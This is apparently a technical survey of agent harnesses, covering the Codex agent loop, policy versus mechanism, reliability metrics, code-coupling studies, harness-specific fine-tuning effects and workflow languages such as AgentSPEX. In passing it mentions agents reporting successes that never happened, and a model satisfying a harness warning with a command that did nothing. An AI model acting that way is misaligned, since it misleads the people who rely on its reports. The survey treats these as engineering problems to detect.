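# Separating the Agent Harness from the Model: Designs and Their Effect on Reliability

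## What an agent harness does, and what separating it means

A large language model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it cannot open a file, run a program or remember an earlier conversation. An agent harness is the software around the model that adds these abilities. It chooses what text the model receives, carries out the actions the model requests, keeps a record of the work and ends the run. The model and harness together form an agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, is a harness for Claude models, and OpenAI's Codex CLI is a harness for OpenAI's models.

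Most harnesses are ordinary programs that tend to mix prompts, retry rules, file locations and stopping conditions in the same code. Pan, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, argue that this makes harnesses hard to inspect, compare and reuse. Several research groups and companies have tried to separate these parts. They hope this will make agents behave more predictably, finish more of their tasks, and fail in ways an engineer can diagnose. How much the harness matters compared with the model is disputed.

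### One coding task, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a small request through Codex CLI. A user asks the agent to add an architecture diagram to the README, the file that introduces a software project.

The harness starts by building a prompt, since the model receives nothing until then. Codex assembles instructions, a list of tools and a list of messages. The tools include one that runs shell commands, one that keeps a plan and one that searches the web. The messages state which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, followed by any standing instructions from the user, the current folder and finally the user's one-sentence request about the diagram. The harness decides everything in the prompt except the user's own words and settings, and some arranging by OpenAI's server.

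Next the model replies. In Bolin's example, the reply contains some reasoning and a request to run `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The model chose this request and could have asked for another tool or answered straight away, but it cannot run anything itself. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of thirty decisions that harnesses make, treats the model as untrusted and its reply as "a request, not a decision". The harness decides whether the command may run, whether a person must approve it and what it can access once it runs. A sandbox, which is a restricted environment for commands, enforces the limits on access. The Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, so tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

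The harness then runs the command and appends the output to the message list, with an identifier that ties the result to the request. Codex leaves the earlier messages unchanged, so the new prompt begins with the old one exactly, and the provider can reuse the computation from the previous call. The harness again determines what information the model receives about its own action. A tool may return nothing, return far too much, or run for ten minutes, and Joshi includes how to handle such cases among the decisions that every harness has to make.

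The harness adds the file's contents to the prompt and calls the model again. The model may then request an edit to the README, check the result and request another edit. Joshi defines a step as one request to the model plus the tool runs that follow it. A turn is everything from the user's message until the user gets control back. A turn can include hundreds of tool calls, each of which lengthens the prompt. The model can take in only a limited amount of text per request, called its context window. Once the conversation passes a set length, the Codex harness replaces the history with a shorter stand-in, a process called compaction. In an early version of Codex, the user had to trigger compaction by hand, and the model wrote the summary.

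The model decides when to stop, but only under a rule that the harness sets. In Bolin's account, the turn ends when the model sends a message that contains no tool call, here a report that it has added the diagram. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents, describes a six-phase loop that also ends when the model chooses to deliver an answer. The harness has other ways to end a turn, and Joshi lists five: a step limit (about a hundred steps in Joshi's own harness, Crewroom), a spending cap, a final failure, a safety stop and a person pressing Stop. Some harnesses accept an ending only through a special finishing tool, so that they can first check for pending work. Harnesses can also wrongly treat a reply as complete. Crewroom stored and displayed a reply as complete when the provider's stream had closed without any signal that the reply was finished.

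The loop in Bolin's example ends when the model stops making tool calls. It never requires a check of the README, so the turn can end without a good diagram. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, starts from this problem, in which an agent meets an obstacle and reports a success that never happened. Macedo proposes using ordinary code to compare the agent's claim with the real state of the files.

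### Model, harness, policy, mechanism and state

Pan and colleagues define a model as a function from a context *c* to an output *y*. An agent wraps one or more calls of that function in a process that keeps state, observes feedback and determines whether to continue. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a controlled comparison of harnesses on medical tasks, defines the harness as three procedures, *h* = (*C*, *U*, *T*). *C* builds the context. *U* executes the model's action, collects the result and updates the state. *T* determines when to stop. An agent is then the pair (*m*, *h*) of a model and a harness. In the README task, *C* assembled the prompt, *U* ran `cat` and stored its output, and *T* ended the turn at the final message. The notation makes it easy to state whether an experiment changes *h* and keeps *m* fixed, or the reverse.

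Sources disagree about exactly what counts as part of the harness. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (Seong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) counts everything except the model, yet lists the choice of model as a harness component. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "scaffold" for what the model works from (instructions, tool descriptions, output format) and "harness" for the loop that runs it, but acknowledges that products such as Claude Code use "harness" for both. Macedo's stricter definition requires a loop, a tool interface, active management of the context, and at least one control that works even if the model does not follow instructions. This excludes a program that simply feeds the whole history back to the model. The broad sense works best for comparing agents, since changing the prompt or the loop changes the agent even when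 the model stays the same.

Inside the harness, Pan and colleagues draw a line between policy and mechanism. Harness policy is the set of choices about how a run should go: its stages and roles, when to check, when to retry, what counts as done. Mechanism is the exact operations that carry those choices out, such as running tools, parsing output, enforcing the sandbox and writing logs. "Do not finalize without evidence from the target file" is policy. The program that opens the file is mechanism. Advice like "be careful" is neither, or at any rate it is weak policy, because it names no behaviour that anyone could observe. (Reinforcement learning has its own use of "policy", for the probability that an agent takes each possible action. Harness policy is a different thing.)

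Run state is whatever the agent must keep between steps: the history, variables, files and progress so far. In the README task, it includes the half-edited file on disk as well as the list of messages. The context window holds only the part of the run state that the harness puts there, which may be little after a compaction.

Pan and colleagues break the work of building a harness into eleven aspects and divide each between written policy and code. The table condenses their two lists.

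| Aspect | Policy: what someone has to choose | Mechanism: what code has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | Stages, branches, roles | Call the model and the tools in turn |
| Tools | When and why to use each kind | Define, dispatch and time out tool calls |
| Context | What to pass on, summarise or withhold | Keep and compress the message history |
| Files and workspace | Required paths, who may overwrite what | Give access to the workspace |
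| Memory and state | What to record and when to update it | Save messages, events and settings |
| Validation and stopping | What evidence closes the run | Run tests, parse and grade the results |
| Safety and permissions | Prohibitions for this kind of task | Sandbox, process limits, allowed tools |
| Runtime defaults | Exceptions a task needs | Timeouts, step limits, model routing |
| Logging and replay | Which stages must leave evidence | Record events and tool calls |
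| Retry and recovery | When to retry, what to try instead | Rerun tools, clean up, reset |
| Budget | How many candidates and retries to allow | Count tokens, time and calls, and enforce caps |

Every aspect of a harness involves both policy and machinery, which is partly why the two get mixed. A programmer who writes a retry loop sets the number of attempts and builds the machinery for them in the same few lines. Pan and colleagues want to move the policy into plain English, but even they advise keeping permissions, safety, evaluation and key parsing logic in code for production systems.

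### Where the loop and the word came from

The pattern of thinking, acting and looking at the result goes back to *ReAct* (2022), a method for prompting a model to interleave reasoning with actions. *ReAct* treats a thought as a kind of action that produces only text. Because a thought changes nothing in the outside world, it brings back no observation. The Codex reply in the README task follows the same pattern, with reasoning first and then a command.

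Two years later, *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) kept the language model fixed and redesigned what it called the agent-computer interface, meaning the commands available to the model and the form in which results come back. The new interface showed at most a hundred lines of a file at a time and rejected edits that broke the code's syntax. On a set of 300 programming tasks, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18% with this interface and 11% with a plain Linux shell. (The paper's headline gain of 10.7 points matches a comparison with a weaker shell agent, which had no worked demonstration in its prompt.) Both scores are very low by 2026 standards, though the design of the comparison is less dated.

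Yang and colleagues did not yet call their interface a harness. Macedo traces the word from horse tack to software engineering, where a test harness is a set of scripts that runs code under controlled conditions, and then to machine learning, where an evaluation harness runs a system through standard tasks and scores it. The last sense still causes confusion, because the test runner for SWE-bench, a well-known set of programming tasks, is also called a harness. An agent harness steers the work as it happens instead of measuring the outcome afterward, as an evaluation harness does.

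The newer sense spread quickly. Pan and colleagues cite several engineering posts, including one from Anthropic in November 2025 on harnesses for long-running agents, one from OpenAI in February 2026 on "harness engineering", and two from LangChain, a maker of tools for building agents, in February and March. Seong and colleagues take the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" from the second LangChain post. By May, Hugging Face had published a glossary, after one of its authors asked about the terms at a machine-learning conference and got differing explanations. In July the word reached policy writing with *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026), a report from the United Nations University. In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) describe a longer shift in which developers looked for capability first in the model's weights, then in its prompts, and now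 in the software around it. They add that many of the largest gains in reliability came without any change to the model. This is their interpretation as reviewers of the field, and confirming it would take controlled experiments.

### Three things that "separation" can mean

Engineers who say that they have separated the harness from the model may have done any of three quite different things.

Separating the harness from the model may mean making the model replaceable, so that the same harness can run several models. Codex sends its requests to an address that the user can change, and any service that follows OpenAI's Responses API (its format for calling a model) can answer them. For this reason, InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) calls Codex independent of any particular model. But Hugging Face lists Codex and Claude Code as tightly coupled to their makers'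 models, and contrasts them with Antigravity CLI and Hermes Agent, which accept any model. Both descriptions are fair, because another company's model will run in Codex, but Codex ships with instructions written for particular OpenAI models. A harness from the model's own developer is called native and one built to work with any model is called neutral, a distinction that concerns how well the harness suits a model as well as whether the two can connect.

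Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives an example of how a harness can become fitted to a particular model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it neared the end of its context window, so Anthropic's engineers added context resets to the harness. They could later swap in Claude Opus 4.5 without changing the harness, but the new model didn't have this problem, so the resets were no longer useful.

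Separating the harness can also mean separating policy from mechanism inside it. In Pan and colleagues' design, a plain-language document holds the policy for one kind of task. A shared runtime, made of a minimal agent and a fixed set of rules for reading such documents, interprets it, and scripts handle the steps that must be exact. A simple test for this kind of separation is whether an engineer can change the retry rule without touching the code that runs the tools. The drawback is that something has to interpret the document, and here a language model does it. Pan and colleagues list uncertain interpretation, dependence on the model, cost and permission risks as weaknesses.

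The third possibility concerns running processes. Anthropic at first kept everything in one container, a self-contained environment on a server: the harness, the record of the session and the sandbox where Claude's code ran. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes this as a common arrangement. If the container failed, the session was lost. Debugging was a worse problem, because a bug in the harness, a lost network packet and a dead container all looked the same from outside. Engineers could tell them apart only by opening a shell inside the container, which often held users' data, so in practice they could not debug it. They then split the system into three services. The harness now calls the sandbox like any other tool. The session is an event log, an append-only record of everything that happened, and it is stored outside the harness, so if a harness crashes, a new one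 reads the log and carries on from the last event.

A system can have any one of these properties and lack the others. Anthropic's service split does not determine how the harness is written, so a harness with tangled code could still recover cleanly from a crash. The service also runs only Claude. Pan and colleagues moved policy into readable documents but ran all their experiments with a single model, GPT-5.4 mini. Evidence about one kind of separation therefore does not apply to another. For example, clean recovery from a dead container is no reason to expect a written policy to raise test scores.

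### Measuring reliability, predictability and debuggability

The benefits that people claim for separation are easy to assert and, without definitions, hard to check.

Understanding reliability requires distinguishing two success rates. Pass@1 is the share of single attempts that succeed, and pass^k is the share of tasks that the agent solves in all of *k* attempts. Two agents can both have a pass@1 of 90% but differ widely in pass^8. If the first has an independent 10% risk of failure on every attempt at every task, its chance of solving a task eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. If the second always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth, its pass^8 is 90%. The two would tie on a leaderboard that shows only pass@1, but most people would much rather work with the second because they can learn to avoid its failures.

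A reliable agent also has to work when conditions are not ideal. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows from aviation and nuclear engineering to divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, measured by twelve metrics. Its measure of robustness to faults is the success rate when tools time out or return errors, divided by the success rate under normal conditions and capped at 1. For agents that change things in the world or keep a memory, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability, which Anthropic sought when it moved the session log out of the container. A reliable harness can therefore be defined as one whose pass^k is high and falls little when parts of the system fail.

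"Predictability" needs more care, because the word has two meanings. For Rabanser and colleagues it concerns confidence: of the tasks on which an agent reports 80% confidence, about 80% should succeed. The better name for that is calibration. A predictable harness, in the sense that matters for its design, is one in which the same task takes the same course when someone runs it again. Rabanser and colleagues call this consistency and measure it for outcomes as

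*C* = (1/*T*) Σ (2*p̂ₜ* − 1)²

where *T* is the number of tasks and *p̂ₜ* is the share of reruns of task *t* that succeed. A task that succeeds every time, or fails every time, contributes 1. A task that succeeds half the time contributes 0. Over many reruns, the agent with the even 10% risk scores about 0.64 and the agent with one hopeless task in ten scores 1. So does an agent that fails at everything, which is why the number means little without a success rate beside it. Rabanser and colleagues also compare the sequence of actions from one run to the next, and the cost. Two runs can reach the same result by different routes, which may not bother the user but will bother an auditor.

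Their twelve metrics do not include debuggability. Anthropic's trouble with the single container, where three different faults looked the same, suggests a way to measure it. An experimenter could plant a known fault in the harness, the network or the sandbox, give an engineer the records of the run, and measure how often and how quickly the engineer identifies the right component. Joshi already tests a harness with scripted stand-ins for the model provider and deliberately planted changes, so the techniques for such an experiment exist. Shorter policy files and fuller logs may well make diagnosis easier, but they are weaker evidence because they do not show that anyone diagnosed a fault.

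For task success, researchers mostly rely on shared benchmarks. Every score on them belongs to a model and a harness together. Four matter most here:

- SWE-bench Verified gives the agent a real software repository and a reported problem, and counts how many problems it resolves.
- Terminal-Bench 2.0 sets long tasks at a Linux command line.
- OSWorld tests whether an agent can operate ordinary applications on a real desktop.
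- τ-Knowledge has the agent serve a simulated customer while it looks up the relevant rules in a large collection of documents.

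## How harness logic gets tangled in source code

Pan and colleagues complain that harness policy is usually buried in program code. The direct way to check this is to read the code, and researchers did so in two 2026 studies. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compared thirteen open-source coding agents along twelve dimensions, including the type of control loop, the file-editing format and the method of shortening the history. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) covered eleven harnesses, six of which were also in Rombaut's set. One of the eleven was Claude Code, which Rombaut had left out because Anthropic distributes it only in compiled form. Barbaste and colleagues used a copy of its source that circulated after it was exposed in March 2026.

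Because neither study measured performance, they can show which parts of a harness depend on one another but not how much those dependencies worsen results. Rombaut also worked alone, using AI assistants to help navigate the code, and later rechecked 296 claims against the repositories. Of these, 267 were correct as written, and most of the 19 corrections concerned line numbers.

### Loops that are hard to replace

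An agent's code has to carry out each step and decide which step comes next. Rombaut found that most of the thirteen agents tightly couple these two jobs. The developers of DARS-Agent, a research system, wanted to add tree search to SWE-agent so that the agent could try several actions at a decision point and pursue the best one. They ended up with a 700-line copy of SWE-agent's original agent class and a parallel 1,382-line version with the search added, so a bug fix in either project no longer carries over to the other.

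In Moatless Tools, another agent in the set, the two jobs are separate. One component carries out a single step, and either a plain loop or a tree search can call it. A configuration setting switches between them without changing the step code. A search that backs up to try another branch also needs the harness to restore the files as they were. DARS-Agent does this by resetting its container and replaying every earlier command. Moatless Tools keeps file changes in memory and copies them at each branch, which takes much less work. The choice of loop therefore depends on how the harness stores its run state as well as how its code is organized.

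*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), which maps five harnesses onto a common reference architecture, describes similar mergers. In Codex, a single data structure handles both the session and context management. Google's Gemini CLI calls the Gemini API directly, with no layer for adapting to other providers. The paper also describes copying. Alibaba's harness, Qwen Code, began as a copy of Gemini CLI.

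None of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues read builds its runtime on a general-purpose agent framework such as LangChain. Each team wrote its own loop, so a better retry rule in one harness has to be rebuilt by hand in the next. In *Harness Engineering as Categorical Architecture*, Banu (2026) describes trying to run the same workflow in a custom runtime and in LangGraph, a library for building agents as graphs. Banu first rewrote the harness logic for LangGraph, and it took ten rounds of code review before the two versions behaved alike. In the later design, both versions call the same function for each stage, so there is no second copy to keep in sync. This is one developer's experience, but sharing code this way is common practice in software engineering.

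### How one change spreads

The smallest harness in both studies, mini-swe-agent, has about a hundred lines of core code and one tool, the shell. Its prompt instructs the model to reply with one thought followed by one command, and a parser extracts the command. If the reply doesn't follow this format, the parser raises a format error. The main loop catches the error, adds a message to the history and calls the model again. After a set number of format errors in a row, the loop ends the run.

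Suppose an engineer edits one sentence of the prompt to change the reply format but doesn't update the parser. The parser now rejects replies that follow the prompt exactly. The retry rule treats these replies as mistakes, the added messages take up space in the context window, and the stopping rule eventually ends the run.

Some of this is unavoidable, since the prompt and the parser have to agree in any harness. In a hundred lines an engineer can at least see the whole chain. Larger harnesses contain dependencies that are much harder to guess:

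- Aider, a programming assistant, has thirteen formats for editing files, each with its own prompts and examples. After an edit it runs a code checker and can run tests, and a failure triggers another model call, up to three times by default. A stricter code checker therefore changes how many calls the agent makes and when it stops.
- SWE-agent drops old tool outputs to save space. Doing this at every step would stop the provider from reusing its previous computation. SWE-agent therefore has a setting that makes the cuts less often, so a rule about context is also a rule about cost.
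- OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, handles repetition through its permission system. Three identical tool calls in a row produce a request for the user's permission. Anyone who rewrites the permission code has to know that loop detection depends on it.

A prompt can also stop matching the code. OpenCode's description of its editing tool tells the model that an edit will fail unless the model has read the file first. Barbaste and colleagues looked for the code that enforces this and found none.

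Assumptions about benchmarks also end up in harness code. SWE-bench uses only Python projects, and AutoCodeRover, an agent built for it, has tools for searching code structure that work only on Python. Four of the benchmark agents in Rombaut's set keep no memory between tasks, which makes sense when the benchmark treats every task as independent. These choices become limitations when someone uses the harness on a company's codebase.

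Mistral Vibe, a production coding agent from the French company Mistral, avoids part of the problem. Before each turn, its loop runs a series of small, separate checks for things like the turn limit, the cost cap, compaction and read-only mode. Developers can add a check without editing the loop, and six agent profiles use the same loop with different sets of checks. Barbaste and colleagues did not find this design in any of the other ten harnesses they studied.

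### How much code surrounds the policy

Pan and colleagues measured how much material surrounds a harness's policy. In Live-SWE-Agent, a coding harness, they counted 60,100 tokens (the word fragments a model reads) of code material across 68 files. Their plain-English version of its policy takes 2,900 tokens in three files. The corresponding figures are 10,500 and 800 tokens for a terminal harness, and 47,500 and 1,400 for one that operates desktop applications.

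The code totals include mechanism, while the English documents contain only policy and need a runtime to execute them, so the twentyfold difference in size does not measure compression. That runtime is built on Codex CLI, which Barbaste and colleagues put at about 1.1 million lines of code. The counts are better evidence of how easy each version is to inspect. Someone who wants to know when Live-SWE-Agent retries may have to search 68 files of code, but only three files of written policy.

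### A stopping rule that failed with another model

The best-documented failure involves the terminal harness in those counts. An automatic search produced that harness for Terminal-Bench 2.0, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. Pan and colleagues ran the released code once on each of 89 tasks, using GPT-5.4 mini instead.

The harness required two calls to a tool named `task_complete` before it would finish. After the first call, it sent the model a checklist and waited for the second. If the next reply did not contain that call, the harness cancelled the pending completion and carried on. GPT-5.4 mini often answered the checklist with the word "DONE" and no tool call. The harness then warned that the reply contained no tool call, and the model satisfied the warning by running a command that did nothing. Later the model would call `task_complete` again, and the process would repeat.

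On one task, `tune-mjcf`, the work already passed the benchmark's checks, but the run continued to its one-hour limit, using 186 rounds and 5.4 million input tokens. Of the 89 runs, 66 timed out, and the model had solved the task in 21 of those. Of the 23 runs that ended normally, 11 succeeded, so the final score was 32 out of 89, or 36%.

The harness lost no points on the 21 solved runs, because the benchmark accepted the finished work whether or not the agent stopped. The score therefore doesn't reflect the fault a user would notice first, which is having to wait for an agent that has already finished. Any lost points must come from the 45 failures. On 19 tasks, GPT-5.4 mini failed with the code harness but succeeded with both natural-language versions of the same policy. All 19 failed runs timed out, with an average of 146 warnings about missing tool calls. This suggests that the stopping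 rule may have caused failures on about a fifth of the benchmark's tasks, but the estimate is rough because the natural-language versions also changed much else in the harness. A rerun that changed only the confirmation step would give a better estimate.

Each rule in this harness is defensible on its own. Asking for confirmation guards against the false reports of success that worried Macedo, and the warning guards against replies that do no work. But with a model that confirms in plain text, the two rules together produced a loop with no reliable exit. The harness treated a reply without a tool call as an error, whereas in Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode it is the normal way to finish. Asking for confirmation before finishing is reasonable for almost any model, but this harness wrongly assumed the exact form the confirmation would take.

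Another trace of the harness's origin was its caching code, which was specific to Anthropic's service. With GPT-5.4 mini, the harness recorded no cached prompt tokens, while the same model drew about 95% of its prompt tokens from the cache through Codex CLI.

### Harness conventions in the model's weights

Rewriting the harness cannot remove every dependency, because some come from the model's training. Developers often fine-tune open models, or train them further, on records of successful agent runs. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, point out that several of the main public collections of these records come from a single harness, OpenHands. They built a relay that translates between a harness and a model, so that an unmodified harness can work with a model it was never designed for. They then compared fine-tuned models with their base models on SWE-bench Verified. The table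 gives the percentage of problems solved in each harness.

| Model | OpenHands | mini-swe-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (base) | 25.2 | 14.0 | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 49.7 | 20.4 | 46.0 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 29.0 | 8.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 52.6 | 37.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 |
| SERA-32B | 54.2 | 26.4 | 33.4 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | 50.5 | 15.6 | 50.8 | 26.2 |

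The Nebius model, fine-tuned on OpenHands runs, scored 29 points lower in mini-swe-agent than in OpenHands, while its base model scored only 11 points lower. Fine-tuning added 24.5 points in OpenHands but 6.4 in mini-swe-agent, so about three quarters of the benefit did not carry over.

SWE-Lego, also trained on OpenHands runs, fell much further in OpenCode, from 52.6% to 8.4%, but for a simpler reason. OpenCode's parser could not read the format of its tool calls, so most runs contained no usable action. A translation layer could plausibly fix that. Two other models at first failed completely in Claude Code because its hardcoded context limit conflicted with the length they had trained on. The team had to work around the limit to record any scores. The team gave up on Codex, which froze after 10 to 18 exchanges even though the relay reported success on every call. The relay apparently did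 not imitate OpenAI's format well enough for Codex.

Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes the divergence and that models without fine-tuning do not show it. Their own table casts doubt on the second claim. Qwen3-32B, with no fine-tuning, fell from 29% in OpenHands to 8% in mini-swe-agent, a larger proportional loss than that of any of the three models fine-tuned from it. The drops for the fine-tuned models could also be exaggerated, because their OpenHands scores are previously reported figures, whereas the team ran the other three harnesses itself. The results support the narrower claim that training on one harness's runs helps most in that harness. Training on several formats does not reliably prevent the drop, since Nex-N1 was trained that way and still scored 35 points lower in mini-swe-agent than in OpenHands.

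They attribute this to models learning a harness's planning patterns, such as how finely to divide the work and when to stop exploring and start editing. To test this, they fine-tuned another Qwen model on 576 successful Claude Code runs that each began with an explicit plan. With no planning step at test time, the model gained 10.0 points in Claude Code, 3.8 in mini-swe-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode. They interpret the gains in unfamiliar harnesses as evidence of a portable planning skill. Some of the improvement did transfer, but the gain was again much larger in the harness that had supplied the training runs.

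### The case for tight coupling

Engineers have reasons to accept some of this. A rule in code runs the same way every time its condition holds, and Pan and colleagues grant that code harnesses give the strongest and most deterministic control. Code can also be cheaper to run. The original Live-SWE-Agent used about 284,000 prompt tokens per task, against 2.2 million for the version in which a model interprets the written policy. (The terminal harness used more tokens than its written counterpart, but it spent many of them going round in circles.)

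A harness can also benefit from being closely fitted to its model. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) argues that no set of tools is best for every model, and that a harness should keep a fixed core and adapt the rest to what each model family learned in training. Harnesses already do this in small ways. When Codex compacts the history in the middle of a turn, it puts the initial context where OpenAI's models were trained to find it. Hermes, an open-source harness from Nous Research, sends extra instructions about tool use to GPT, Gemini and several other model families but never to Claude, and comments in its code cite the failures that led to each choice.

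Hermes works with many providers, however, so a harness can fit a model closely without being tied to one provider. Barbaste and colleagues found that three harnesses open to many providers use most of the same provider-specific features as the vendors' own products. This requires extra code for each provider, about 1,400 lines of adjustments in OpenCode's case. They see control over updates as the only remaining advantage of tight coupling. OpenAI can change Codex's prompts, reasoning levels and tool settings for a new model from its own servers, without shipping a new version of the program. It can do so because even Codex, the harness most closely tied to its vendor, now receives those prompts as data instead of having them in its compiled code.

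A harness written for one company's models can still work well with another's. *DAR* (2026), a study of how agents apply legal and other rules, ran several harnesses with open models. On numerical questions about tax statutes, Claude Code gave the best accuracy for three of the four Qwen models tested in it. On a harder task about airline rules, it reached only 5 to 11% with Qwen models, while Codex and Terminus-2, a neutral harness, stayed close to zero. Claude Code and Codex are both native harnesses, each designed for a single provider, so a reader could not have predicted from their source code alone which of them would suit Qwen.

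## Workflows written as specifications and run by an interpreter

One way to separate the order of the work from the rest of the harness is to use a workflow language. The author lists the steps, branches and loops in a structured text file, and a general-purpose program called an interpreter reads the file and carries them out. The model works inside each step but doesn't choose which step comes next, and the same interpreter can run any number of workflows. In a loop like Codex's, by contrast, the model picks the next action on every round. In a hand-written pipeline, a programmer sets the order in advance, in the same Python code that calls the model and parses its replies.

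### The AgentSPEX language

*AgentSPEX* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a language of this kind and the harness that runs it. Its files use YAML, an indented text format often used for configuration. Each file has a name, a goal, settings such as the model and the permitted tools, input parameters and a list of operations.

Every operation has a type that determines how the interpreter runs it. `if` and `switch` choose a branch. `while` repeats a block up to a set limit, `for_each` works through a list, and `parallel` runs several operations at once. `call` runs another workflow file as a submodule, passing it parameters and getting a value back.

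Two of the types, `task` and `step`, send an instruction to the model. A `task` starts a new conversation, while a `step` continues an existing one, so the model still receives the earlier instructions, replies and tool results. To pass information between operations, an author uses `save_as` to store a result in a named variable, then puts the variable's name in double curly brackets wherever a later instruction uses it.

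The choice between a `task` and a `step` determines how much context the model keeps. A `task` leaves old search results and abandoned ideas out of the prompt, which makes the prompt shorter and removes distractions, but the model also loses anything that wasn't saved in variables. A `step` keeps everything, so its prompt grows with every round.

The file names every step and variable, so a program can check it before any model runs. Wang and colleagues demonstrate this on a module that extracts a citation from a downloaded paper. They attach conditions to each step, such as a valid file path at the start and a well-formed bibliography entry afterwards. A checker first confirms that the conditions are compatible, then that a real run met them. The condition on the paper's title only requires it to contain some text, so a run that extracted the wrong title would pass.

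### One research workflow from file to report

Wang and colleagues give a short example of a workflow that researches a topic and writes a report on it. Its parameters are the topic (improving the reasoning of language models through human feedback) and a location for the report. Its settings allow two tools, web search and file writing, and it has three operations.

The interpreter starts by checking the file's structure and applying the settings. The first operation is a `task` to produce a list of search queries. The interpreter inserts the topic into the instruction and passes the completed instruction to the executor, the part of the harness that communicates with the model. The executor opens a new conversation and runs the same loop as Codex for this one operation. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call or the run reaches a limit on tool calls or tokens. The interpreter then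 stores the answer as `search_queries`.

The second operation is a `call`. The interpreter opens a separate file for searching and summarizing, passes it the queries, and runs its operations in the same way, with their own variables. It then stores the returned value in `paper_summary`. Each operation gets a number showing its place in the nesting, which makes the log easier to follow. The harness saves a checkpoint after each step so that an interrupted run can resume.

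The last operation is another `task`. Its prompt contains the summary and the location for the report, but not the searches that produced the summary. The model writes the file and replies without a tool call. No operations remain, so the run ends.

The author has fixed the order of the three operations and what the last one sees. The model chooses the queries, the wording and when each operation is finished. The author has less control than this suggests, because both tools are available throughout and the model could write the whole report during the first `task`. As in the README example, no operation checks that the report exists. The language can express such a check, but the author has to remember to add it.

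### How other systems divide the decisions

*A Declarative Language for Building And Orchestrating LLM-Powered Agent Workflows* (Daunis, 2025) describes a pipeline language that PayPal tried out on product search, shopping carts and checkout. Developers build a pipeline with a library that checks for undefined variables and unreachable steps, then compiles the pipeline to JSON. Programs in Java, Python or Go can then run the JSON.

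Daunis distinguishes functions from tools. A function runs whenever the pipeline reaches it, with arguments that the pipeline supplies. A tool runs only if the model picks it, at a point where the pipeline issues a `toolRequest`. An author can therefore have the pipeline calculate tax every time and leave the model to decide whether to search for products. Branches follow an exact rule. If σ stands for the stored variables and *P* for the rest of the pipeline, then

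⟨when(*C*, *P*₁, *P*₂); *P*, σ⟩ → ⟨*P*₁; *P*, σ⟩ if *C* is true in σ, and ⟨*P*₂; *P*, σ⟩ if it is not.

The next step depends only on stored values, but a stored value can be the model's own output. One of Daunis's examples starts the search branch if the model's response contains the word "search". If the model responds in ordinary prose, "no search needed" would also start the branch.

PayPal compared the language with a conventional implementation on 1,000 customer sessions, using GPT-4o in both. Task success rose from 78% to 89%, the average number of steps fell from 9.2 to 6.4, and the time to add a tool or change a workflow fell from 8.5 hours to 2. These differences are large, but they come from one pair of programs, and Daunis does not define success. In a worked example, Daunis credits the shorter route mainly to parallel execution and better use of conditions, which ordinary code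 can also have. The team could undo a bad change at once by restoring an earlier pipeline, without restarting the service. But finding the cause of a fault could be harder, because error traces through nested pipelines and tool calls obscured where it began.

In LangGraph, a developer builds the workflow in Python as a graph. Each node is a piece of code that may call a model or a tool, the edges determine which node can follow, and the nodes share a common state. LangGraph can fix the order of work as firmly as AgentSPEX does, but the order is part of a program. *SPL* (2026), which proposes another workflow language, classes LangGraph as imperative for this reason, and Wang and colleagues object that people who don't program cannot edit such workflows. But a Python node can do anything Python can, whereas a workflow language is limited to its vocabulary. Daunis allows custom functions to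 get around that limit and concedes that they break the declarative design.

Salesforce's *Agent Script* lets the developer decide how much freedom the model has at each decision. An action can carry a condition, and the action is hidden from the model until that condition holds. The developer can give an input a fixed source or write three dots to have the model fill it in from the conversation. Salesforce writes the same product-return agent three times to show the range. The strictest version amounts to a state machine, in which the model does little more than turn the customer's words into values. The loosest lets the model choose the sequence of actions and most of the inputs, but it still cannot look up an order before verifying the customer. A developer can test that rule without calling a model. Salesforce gives no measurements of how well any of the three versions works.

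| System | Form | Fixed in advance | Left to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSPEX | YAML file | Order of operations, branches, loops, what each operation sees | Tool use and wording within an operation, when it is finished |
| PayPal's language | Library code compiled to JSON | Sequence, function calls, points where tools are allowed | Which tools to use at those points |
| LangGraph | Python program | Nodes, possible edges, shared state | Whatever the nodes ask of it, sometimes including the choice of edge |
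| Agent Script | Single text file | When each action becomes available, the source of fixed inputs | Choice among available actions, open inputs, wording |

Wang and colleagues ran a small user study of AgentSPEX and LangGraph. They showed 23 people, generally with programming experience, the same agent written in both frameworks, with the names hidden. In an online form, they asked participants what the agent did, which version was easier to read, which made the prompts easier to find, and which they would choose for a new workflow and for a complex one. Participants generally found AgentSPEX easier to read, found its prompts more easily, and preferred it for starting from scratch. Most chose LangGraph for complex workflows, and some described it as customizable and "more rigorous".

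Wang and colleagues answer this doubt with three demonstration agents, which research a topic in depth, propose scientific studies and review papers. These agents show that the language's designers can build complex workflows in it, but not that other people can. Wang and colleagues also give no counts for the preferences. Nobody in the study had to write, change or repair a workflow, so the result is about how readable the files look and doesn't show whether engineers find faults faster.

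### Open standards for agent specifications

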